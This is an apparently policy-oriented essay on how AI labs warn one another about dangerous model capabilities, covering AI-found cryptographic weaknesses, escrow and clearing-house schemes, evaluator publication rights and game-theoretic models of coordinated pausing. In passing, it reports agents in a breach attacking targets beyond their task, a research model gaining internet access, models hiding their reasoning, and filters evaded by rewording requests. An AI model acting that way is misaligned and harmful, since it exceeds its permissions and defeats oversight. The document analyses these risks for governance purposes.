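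In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but it did not say that anyone had broken them, so people guessed. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, searched the guidance for clues and suspected a particular family of methods. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that the government had briefed his company and advised people to assume that both main families were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the notices. Soghoian (2026) collected these statements in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* and warned that panic could push companies into a rushed and disruptive switch.

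Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell by more than 20%, and the rival currency Ethereum fell by 15%, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). Wheatley ties the fall to a disclosure on Friday, while Reuters traces it to Wednesday's notices. Either way, investors were selling before the labs published their joint statement on Saturday. The fall shows how frightened investors were, but it is poor evidence about the weaknesses, because most investors knew no more than anyone else.

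Anthropic added to the confusion by publishing research on November 30 about a theoretical attack against two of the new post-quantum methods. Many readers assumed that the government's warning was about this work, and Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not establish on December 2 whether it was. Three days later, the labs said that the warning and the research were unrelated. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, called the process "messy and confusing".

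The published research had caused concern too, but outsiders could examine it. Anthropic had shown it to independent cryptographers beforehand, and they explained that the attack needed far more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already impractical. No independent expert could publicly give a similar assessment of the secret findings. The closest equivalent came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the centre's chief technical officer called the discovery new and valid but agreed that it was no immediate threat. Anthropic could share the published research safely because it had no practical use to an attacker. The same openness might have been dangerous with the secret findings, but the agencies could have let a few outside cryptographers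 see them and publish a short verdict without the details.

The agencies also gave people less information than OpenSSL's developers had given in 2016, since they didn't say what was affected or when they would release further details. They did tell people to list every place where they used the older methods and start replacing them.

### When did each lab learn of the other's finding?

The labs have not said when or how each learned of the other's discovery. They knew by December 5, when they issued the joint statement, and probably by December 2, when both supported the government's call. The phrase "separately found" describes how they made the discoveries and leaves open whether they talked afterwards. One lab may have told the other, the NSA may have told both, or neither may have known until the government began preparing its notice.

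If Anthropic paused in October and OpenAI paused weeks later, the NSA may have been dealing with each lab separately. This is weak evidence, because the agency could have had other reasons for asking at different times, and the dates come from anonymous sources.

The answer matters because a second discovery makes the first more urgent. A lab that thinks it alone has found a weakness may expect the secret to hold for a long time. Once it learns that a competitor has found one too, it should expect more labs to follow. With Meltdown and Spectre, researchers outside the embargo found the same flaws before it ended. Wheatley reports that some experts think the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind the leading American ones. If that is right and Anthropic had its result by October, a Chinese lab could have a similar one by January.

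Only the government is known to have received both labs' reports. It could have told each lab that another company had found something similar, without saying which company or how. This would have revealed very little and could have changed both labs' plans.

### Speed, route and who was left out

Once somebody had found the problem, the breach warning spread much faster than the cryptography warning. Anthropic told Irregular after three days, OpenAI heard after five, and the public heard after six. In the cryptography case, more than a month passed between Anthropic's reported pause and the notices of December 2, or more than two months counting from the summer talks.

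Some of that delay was reasonable. Irregular could close a connection in an afternoon, but replacing cryptography takes years, so a delay of a few weeks matters less. It still matters to anyone who needs to keep secrets for years. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, and each month of delay gives them another month of information.

Unlike Irregular, the NSA could check the labs' mathematics, brief an ally and get eight large companies to support the same advice. But when the labs told the government about their progress, it asked them to stop. One source told Reuters that Anthropic's researchers were extremely frustrated and feared that Chinese labs would catch up, according to Wheatley. A lab that expects to have to stop while its competitors continue for another month has a reason to delay reporting its next discovery.

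The NSA is considering a rule that would let it see any significant AI discovery in code-breaking first. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Soghoian objects that the NSA also breaks codes, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a weakness secret for its own use. The NSA did warn the public in this case, which counts against Soghoian's suspicion, but outsiders do not know whether it had found the weaknesses earlier.

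Most of the people left out of the breach warning had already been harmed, and the labs contacted them after finding the incidents. In the cryptography case, the people left out were the ones who would have to do the repairs. Valsorda, whose library is part of a lot of other software, was working from hints in a government advisory. Soghoian understands that the experts who do know have promised to keep quiet and could lose access to further information if they talk.

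Other AI developers also needed a warning, because their next models might find the same weaknesses. Meta and SpaceXAI were not among the eight companies that backed the notices on December 2, though the government may have briefed them anyway. If it did not, they could learn from the December 5 statement that unreleased models at two competing labs had found such weaknesses and that both labs were adding safeguards in response. A developer about to release an open-weight model would have needed this information before anyone could download the model.

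## How can a lab warn a rival without giving away its secrets?

When Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their cryptographic findings in December, they told other developers little more than that a danger existed. A lab that wants a competitor's safety team to act within days will usually have to say more, but it can do so without explaining how it built its model.

### Four things a warning can contain

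The further down this table a lab goes, the more it usually gives away:

| Content | Example | What a competitor could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The danger exists | "Models can now write working browser exploits." | The knowledge that this is possible |
| The test that shows it | A set of flawed programs, with instructions for running a model on them | A measure of its own progress, and practice problems for training |
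| The safeguard that works | A filter that blocks requests for exploits | Months of engineering work, and perhaps an earlier launch |
| The method that produced the ability | Training data and techniques | The ability itself |

A rival's safety team needs to know which dangerous abilities its own model has and how to block them. It rarely needs to know how another lab trained its model to do that. US law protects a training method as a trade secret only if the method is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a lab that emailed its method to a rival without a confidentiality agreement could lose that protection. Anyone who obtained the email could also try to build a second model with the same ability and no safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the same two reasons for not publishing everything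 relevant to safety: some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as training information, is commercially sensitive.

The exception is when the lab's method itself causes the danger. If a new training technique made models hide their reasoning, a lab would have to describe the technique, at least roughly, to warn others against using it.

Tests and safeguards can be hazardous to share too. A test of biological knowledge may contain dangerous answers, and an attacker who learns what a filter looks for can word requests to avoid it. A competitor could also train its model on the test, and a high score would then mean little.

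Even a warning without technical details has commercial value. Research is expensive partly because most ideas fail, so a company that knows an ability is achievable can put more people and computing power into reaching it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek may already have been close to building one, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's announcement helped. A lab can avoid naming the model that has a dangerous ability, but a rival told to check for browser exploits will assume that some model can write them.

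### Agreements and clean teams

The simplest protection is a contract that limits what the recipient may do with a warning, like the Frontier Model Forum's rule that members may use shared information only for safety and security. A contract also helps preserve the sender's trade secrets. But a lab that suspects a breach must prove it, probably in a lawsuit that ends long after the rival's product has launched. Traffic Light Protocol labels also depend on recipients keeping their promises.

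Companies planning a merger use a stricter arrangement called a clean team. They remain competitors until the deal closes, so their sales managers should not see each other's prices and customer contracts. Instead, the clean team, often outside lawyers, consultants and employees who have no part in pricing or sales, studies both companies' files. It gives executives only general conclusions, such as how much the merger would save. If the deal collapses, employees on the team may have to stay out of sales jobs for a time.

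A lab could name a small team in advance to receive warnings. The team would run the sender's test on its own lab's model and tell the managers in charge of the launch only whether the model needed stronger safeguards. This would keep the test away from product staff, but the managers would want to know why the launch was delayed, and any convincing answer would reveal part of the warning. Team members who later moved to product work would also still know what they had read. At a small lab, the same researchers may both test and improve models, so there would be nobody to put on the team who doesn't also work on the product.

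METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, separates its staff in much the same way because it sees several labs' unreleased models. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know what an unreleased model can do, when METR is testing it and which lab made it, and they refer to the model by a codename.

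### Clearing houses and hashed matching

A clearing house is a neutral body that receives warnings, removes whatever is sensitive and passes on the rest. It would remove the sender's name and the date of the finding, which could hint at a coming launch because labs often run safety tests shortly before one. With so few labs, recipients could often guess the sender anyway. The clearing house could hide the sender better by saving up warnings and sending them once a month, but then an urgent warning would arrive too late. The clearing house would also hold every lab's secrets in one place, so a break-in there could do more damage than one at any single lab.

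Labs can also compare information without showing it to each other by exchanging hashes, as social media companies do with terrorist videos. This works well for exact copies of something, such as a malicious file, but poorly for anything a rival could guess. The older internet address system, still widely used, has about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in minutes to see which are on a list. Descriptions of dangerous abilities would be even easier to guess. If labs chose them from 200 standard phrases, a rival could hash all 200 and read every entry.

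A neutral party can prevent such guessing by mixing a secret key into every hash. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection goes further and lets two companies find the entries their lists share while learning almost nothing about the others. Two labs could use it to compare lists of suspicious accounts, but it would not help a lab learn about something only its rival had found, because that entry would have no match.

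### Information escrow

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) examines a way to help people who are afraid to speak first. Someone deposits sealed information with an escrow agent, who releases it only if a preset condition is met. The paper's main proposal is for sexual harassment at universities, where a victim may fear being the only accuser. The agent would hold each complaint until someone else accused the same person, then forward both.

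A lab that speaks first also risks showing a competitor what is possible and getting nothing in return. In this respect, labs are more like users of the dating services that the article also discusses than like harassment victims, who mainly fear the accused. Someone who admits to a crush fears the response of the person who might make a matching deposit, and a lab's possible match is likewise its competitor.

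An escrow for labs could work like this:

1. On day 0, Lab A finds that its unreleased model can write browser exploits. It fills in a standard form describing the ability and how it tested for it, and deposits the form with the agent. The agent tells nobody.
2. On day 20, Lab B makes the same finding about its own model and deposits a form.
3. The agent compares the two forms, decides that they match and tells both labs that day.

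Once an escrow matches their reports, each lab knows that a competitor has the same ability, so neither can expect the secret to last. Their safety teams can then compare tests and filters with less to lose. The match is also evidence that the danger is real. Ayres and Unkovic argue that similar accounts are more credible when neither person knew about the other's, because neither could have copied it. The separate cryptographic findings at Anthropic and OpenAI would have suited an escrow well.

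The agent would need technical expertise. If one lab reports that its model "writes browser exploits" and another that its model "takes control of phones", the agent has to decide whether they have found the same thing. Defining a match too broadly would reveal one lab's finding to another that had found something different, while defining it too narrowly would miss real matches. Ayres and Unkovic considered an agent that mechanically compares identifying details, such as an accused person's email address. They tentatively rejected this and recommended letting the agent read deposits and refuse any that seem insufficient or made in bad faith.

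A lab could act in bad faith by depositing an invented finding to see whether it got a match. Dating escrows give some idea of how freely people use a free system. At Yale in 2004, 773 people submitted 5,143 crushes, an average of more than six each, which produced 856 matched couples. A lab might similarly file a form for every ability it wondered about. The agent could discourage this by requiring test records with each deposit and banning any lab that faked them.

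### When only one lab has made the finding

In the example, Lab B had already found the danger through its own tests, so it no longer needed the warning when it learned from the escrow that someone else knew. If Lab B had never tested for exploits, it would have had nothing to deposit and would have received no warning, even if it had been about to release a dangerous model. This would be the normal case, because a capability jump starts with one lab.

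Ayres and Unkovic call a deposit that is never matched "orphaned". They simulated a university where professors harassed up to four students each. With a threshold of two complaints, nearly 75% of deposits were orphaned, including every deposit about a professor who had harassed only one student. Raising the threshold to three increased the share to 97%. These figures rest on professors' and students' guesses, collected informally, about how victims would behave, but a real program had a worse record. In the early 2000s, Nebraska offered litigants an escrow for settlement offers. Litigants deposited 252 offers, and only one case settled that way, apparently because most offers got no reply.

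A time limit would solve the problem for labs. If no match arrived by a set day, the agent would send the finding to every participating lab. The article describes a website with a similar default. Unless users logged in to stop it, the site assumed they had died and sent their final messages. The table shows when Lab B would hear about Lab A's finding under different limits.

| Time limit | If B makes the same finding on day 20 | If B never tests for it |
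|---|---|---|
| None | Day 20 | Never |
| 30 days | Day 20 | Day 30 |
| 14 days | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| 3 days | Day 3 | Day 3 |

Only the two shorter limits give Lab B any warning before it makes the finding itself, but they also remove most of the escrow's appeal to Lab A. Suppose Lab B is equally likely to make the finding on any of the 90 days after Lab A's deposit. With a 14-day limit, a match would come before the limit expired only about 16% of the time. In the other cases, Lab A would reveal its finding to competitors that had nothing to offer in exchange. Lab A might therefore wait to deposit until just before its own launch, or not deposit at all.

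The agent could soften this by releasing only part of the deposit. When the time ran out, it could tell other labs which ability to test for, but keep the test and its results sealed until another lab made a matching deposit. Lab A would then give away the least valuable part of what it knew. The agent would also have to prevent Lab A from withdrawing the deposit, since the lab's sales staff might object as the deadline approached.

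An escrow can also reduce the number of warnings when many people would otherwise have spoken openly. In the main simulation, victims had a 10% chance of complaining openly without an escrow, and adding one raised the chance that a harasser would face an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%. When the chance of complaining openly was set at 70%, adding an escrow lowered the chance of an investigation slightly, from 94.6% to 93.8%, because some victims who would have complained openly made a deposit instead and never found a match. Labs rarely seem to warn each other directly, so an escrow would probably displace few direct warnings. Even so, a lab that is ready to warn a rival directly should not treat a deposit as a substitute. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors complain openly at any time, and labs would need the same freedom.

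### False and exaggerated warnings

A lab may distrust even a true warning, because a rival could win customers by persuading it to delay a launch. If Lab A wants to warn Lab B, it can make the warning more credible by sending a test that Lab B can run itself. Suppose Lab A sends 50 flawed programs and reports that its older model could exploit two of them. Lab B runs its unreleased model on the same programs, and the model exploits 30. Lab B now has evidence that its model needs safeguards, whether or not Lab A told the truth about the older one. Lab B can also inspect the programs to check that the test isn't trivially easy.

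A low score is harder to interpret, and one low score doesn't show that Lab A was lying. Lab B's model may not have the ability yet but may acquire it in the next round of training, so Lab B should repeat the test on each new version before release. The model may also have the ability but fail because Lab B gave it too little time or the wrong tools. To help prevent this, Lab A should explain exactly how it ran the test.

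Some tests, especially in biology, aren't safe for labs to share with each other. A neutral evaluator could run such a test on both labs' models and report only whether each model had crossed a threshold. METR needs at least a week or two for an evaluation, so this might not help before an imminent launch. The results could still show afterwards that a lab had exaggerated its warning, which would make it harder for that lab to get others to take its next warning seriously.

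Warnings can also be too mild. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall speedup of more than a factor of two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

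The public sentence may have been true, but a competitor could have taken it to mean that Anthropic was well below its early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. A short warning should therefore include a range or a confidence level. "Probably not yet, but we can't rule it out" reveals no more about the method than "not yet" does, and it gives a rival a better reason to check.

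### What may staff say?

Even a good channel for warnings will go unused if the people who find a danger are afraid to report it. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own inquiry.

When OpenAI fired three safety researchers, it said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On October 9 it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It has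 not said publicly what information each person mishandled.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny doing anything outside their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he replies that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that the executive had given her this access for recruiting and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. They write that she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. They also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to The Information.

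Balesni's case is the closest to a warning between rivals. He was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable, so people can monitor it for signs of trouble. The work required a lot of contact with outsiders. According to the letter, he coordinated with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

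Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared, and both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it, so someone could have acted in good faith and still crossed a line the company considered clear. But a researcher at any lab thinking of calling a competitor will have noticed that two people whose work included outside contact lost their jobs, and that OpenAI has not explained precisely why.

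The law would give that researcher little protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law, but it doesn't cover telling a competitor.

The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. A lab's written rule could let named safety staff, without asking anyone, tell their counterparts at rival labs that a danger exists. They would need approval to send a test or a safeguard, and could not describe the method unless it was the source of the danger. The company would also benefit, because it could point to a specific rule if somebody broke it.

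### What may outside evaluators publish?

Evaluators can warn other labs by publishing what they find, if the lab they are examining allows it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But both companies were privately seeking significant control over publication, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. A third person said that the information a lab most wants to protect can be what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

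Until at least October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what outside evaluators publish, according to sources cited in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms still learning how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say so if the cuts are large.

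Letting an evaluator disclose that a lab removed information is a useful compromise. When METR assessed Anthropic's research speed, it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and to say whether its findings depended heavily on the missing information. A competitor reading the assessment would at least know that stronger evidence existed. But METR found some of the removed information hard to describe without revealing it.

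Earlier in the year METR had accepted looser terms. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that companies removed some supporting details without an explicit note in the text. METR showed the companies a draft a week before publication, for information rather than approval. It also offered a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company drop out without METR announcing it. METR said that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this influenced the design.

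Reuters reports that another precaution under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets much as a clean team does, but it would also remove the people most likely to notice that two labs have the same problem. Irregular was able to warn OpenAI about its faulty test network in July because it worked for several labs. METR's internal barriers have a similar drawback, since a researcher who finds a danger in one lab's unreleased model can't mention it to a colleague testing another lab's model. Labs could reduce this problem by adding a contract clause that lets an evaluator tell its other clients which ability to test for, without saying where it learned of the danger.

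## Could rivals agree to slow down together?

A company may press ahead even if its safety team believes a rival's warning. Pausing hurts a company most when its competitors keep going, so it has to guess what they will do before deciding.

### The choice in numbers

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to pause or race. The numbers in this table are invented and stand for everything a lab cares about, including profit and avoiding disaster.

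| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | Each gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | Each gets 2 |

Both labs do best if both pause. But if Lab A expects Lab B to race, it should race too and get 2 instead of 0. Let *p* be the probability Lab A assigns to Lab B pausing. On average, pausing gives Lab A 4*p*, while racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

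A credible warning can change Lab A's choice. If Lab A thinks Lab B is 60% likely to pause, pausing is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. At 70%, pausing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7. A warning from Lab B could raise Lab A's estimate that much, because a lab that has just reported a danger has an obvious reason to stop. The warning might also convince Lab A that a race is more dangerous than it had thought. If racing together is worth only 1 to each lab, Lab A should pause whenever it thinks Lab B is more than 50% likely to pause.

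A lab that races alone could win most of the market, so that outcome might be worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any probability. Even if Lab A were certain that Lab B would pause, it would get 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. Both labs would sincerely prefer a joint pause to a race, but talking could not get them to pause unless something changed the payoffs. For example, a penalty worth 2 for breaking a promise to pause would reduce the 5 back to 3.

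Game theorists call the version with the 5 a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the name to the labs in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the name fits. It argues that advocates of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that can match people at most mental work) overestimate the prize and overlook how one side's race makes its opponents race too. If that is right, the true payoff is closer to 3 than to 5.

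### When would profit-seeking firms slow down?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out the payoffs in a model of two competing firms. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to improve its AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant speed, slower than the firms' full speed. Whenever the better of the two AIs is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever. A firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

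The outcome depends on four quantities: *λ*, the risk of disaster in a race, expressed as a constant rate; *g*, the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed; *α*, how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit; and *β*, how fast its rival's progress lowers that profit. "Pacing" here means advancing no faster than safety research.

| Risk of disaster | Stable behavior | Example with *g* = ½, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 |
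|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only | *λ* below 0.5 |
| In between | Either racing or pacing | *λ* from 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only | *λ* above 1 |

At low risk, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they have no reason to agree to slow down. The model counts only the firms' lost profits, so the public might still badly want them to slow down. At intermediate risk, the firms are in much the same position as the labs in the first table. Both would prefer to pace together, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down alone against a rival determined to race ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That loss is small, but it is enough to deter a firm that cares only about profit.

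Pacing also requires whichever firm is ahead to sacrifice its lead and let its rival catch up before the two advance together. If safety research is too far behind, the leader won't wait. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, so a lab that shares its safety methods may also make its rivals more willing to slow down.

### Can knowing more about a rival make things worse?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that teams in an AI race can become more dangerous when they know more about each other's capabilities. Their model has four parts:

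1. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
2. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of safety. The team with the highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to its level of safety. Otherwise, there is a disaster.
4. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Seeing another team win safely is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much a team hates losing.

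A large *μ* means that skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains a team little. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know about capabilities | *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, but one that is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. More competitors make a close race more likely, so with five teams instead of two, the 42% in the table rises to 67%.

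The second column shows that public information can be safer than private information. When rivals care less about losing and skill matters little, publishing everyone's capabilities reduces the risk from 78% to 67%. In both columns, the risk is lowest when no lab knows anyone's capabilities, including its own, but that is hardly realistic for labs that test their own models and can buy access to each other's.

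The model also leaves out most of what a warning could achieve. Teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other later. They already know how likely a disaster is, so they can't learn from a warning that the danger is greater than they thought. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model treats a disaster as equally bad for every team. A team that expected the winner to suffer most, through lawsuits or lost customers, would have more reason to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues themselves pointed out that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust an agreement requires.

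Fudenberg and Koh reached a different conclusion about secrecy by letting firms respond to each other over time. In another version of their model, a firm can hide its newest capabilities for a fixed period before releasing them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival notices. At low risk, firms race regardless of the delay. At intermediate risk, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough, and at high risk they can sustain it however long the delay is. In this model, a firm can use information about its rival to catch it cheating, whereas a team in the 2013 model uses such information only to judge how hard it has to compete.

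How a warning describes the danger may also matter. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers risks that persist after firms stop advancing. Firms facing such risks stop only if going further would raise them. A danger that is already severe but no longer growing can even prolong the race, because firms that expect disaster anyway have little left to protect. Fudenberg and Koh found that greater danger favors restraint, but in their model, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, a pause improves safety because safety research catches up and removes the danger. A lab that wants a rival to stop should explain what the next step would make worse and what both labs could fix if they waited.

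*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory game in which players repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster but added to their own risk. Players who fell behind leaned toward the unsafe choice. A game with small stakes is weak evidence about a company with boards and lawyers, but it gives labs another reason to leave their own progress out of a warning. A rival told "test for browser exploits" is less likely to speed up than one told "we are four months ahead of you, so test for browser exploits."

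### Coordinated pausing, from public pressure to law

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. The model's developer would pause certain research and development and notify the others, which would pause related work. They would then study the danger and add precautions, and each would resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. For example, if Lab A's model started writing browser exploits, Lab B would also stop work on similar abilities, even if its own model had not failed a test.

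The paper describes four versions of the scheme, which differ in what would make a lab stop:

| Version | Why a lab would pause | Legal difficulty | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public would criticize it for continuing | Small if each lab decides alone | Outsiders may not know that a model failed |
| Agreement among developers | It promised its competitors | A court could treat the deal as an output restraint | Labs can cheat or leave |
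| Shared auditor | One auditor tests every lab's models, and all agree to pause if any model fails | The labs still have an agreement, even if an auditor runs it | Every lab must show the auditor its unreleased models |
| Legal duty | A regulator can punish it | Congress would have to pass a law | The law may not reach foreign labs |

Alaga and Schuett considered a coordinated slowdown promising but saw antitrust law as a major obstacle. A legal duty to slow down largely avoids that obstacle, because labs would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. It is also the only version that reliably changes labs' incentives, since a large enough fine removes the temptation to race ahead while others slow down. Public pressure can also reduce that temptation to some extent, if customers and staff would leave a lab that ignored a known danger.

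All four versions depend on the tests. If failing a test stops the whole industry, a lab has reason to make its tests easy or run them late. A lab that has fallen behind might welcome a failure, because it would stop the leader as well. A shared auditor reduces both problems by choosing and running the tests itself. But tests that miss a danger would give every lab the same false reassurance, and METR's trouble measuring Mythos Preview shows how quickly a good test can become outdated.

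Labs could also spend a pause buying chips and planning experiments, then advance unusually fast once it ended. Tying the end of the pause to safety thresholds helps if the thresholds require working safeguards, because a lab then can't simply wait for a set date. But thresholds also make the pause harder to plan for, and a company that can't tell investors when its next model will be ready is less likely to sign up.

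### What companies have promised

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. A lab that kept this promise would remove its leading rival's fear of being overtaken. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival's values and safety practices were good enough, and the charter left the details to later agreements. The promise also offers little help with a sudden jump in AI's ability to write exploits, which could be urgent long before anyone agreed that AGI was two years away.

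More recent promises, made in labs' safety frameworks, cover what a company will do if its competitors are less careful. These documents explain when a lab will test its models and what protections it will require. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

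Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its decision to adopt the planned protections might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Anthropic moved in the same direction in February 2026, when it replaced its 2023 promise not to train more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards for them. Time reported that the company would now delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

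These terms make sense given the payoff of 0 for pausing alone, but they only explain when each company may do less because others are doing less. No company promises to pause if its competitors do, though such a promise would raise Lab A's estimate of *p*. A lab could write and publish one on its own: "If two other leading developers verifiably stop training models above this level, we will stop within a week." Antitrust lawyers would worry that competitors might treat the promise as an offer and accept it.

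### The pauses and talks of 2026

Labs began pausing work in the summer of 2026, mostly in response to their own accidents. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios. In August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

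Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and should use the extra time to add serious controls. In July, according to the Washington think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

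Dario Amodei took up the idea on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were increasingly being used to build their successors. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face breach had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but that an extra year or two of safety research now could greatly reduce the risk.

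His plan had three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, gives a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as a possible starting point for those intergovernmental agreements. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

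On September 15 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for the antitrust waiver that Amodei had suggested, and compared the work to safety cooperation among airlines, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The comparison supports sharing warnings better than it supports a joint delay, because airlines tell each other about faulty parts and near misses but don't agree to fly fewer planes.

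The talks seem to have been mainly about a new institution. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the companies were exploring a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a mostly industry-funded organization that would test the most powerful models before release. It would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers regulate themselves under government oversight. The proposal resembles Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor, but nobody has said publicly that all the labs would have to pause if one model failed.

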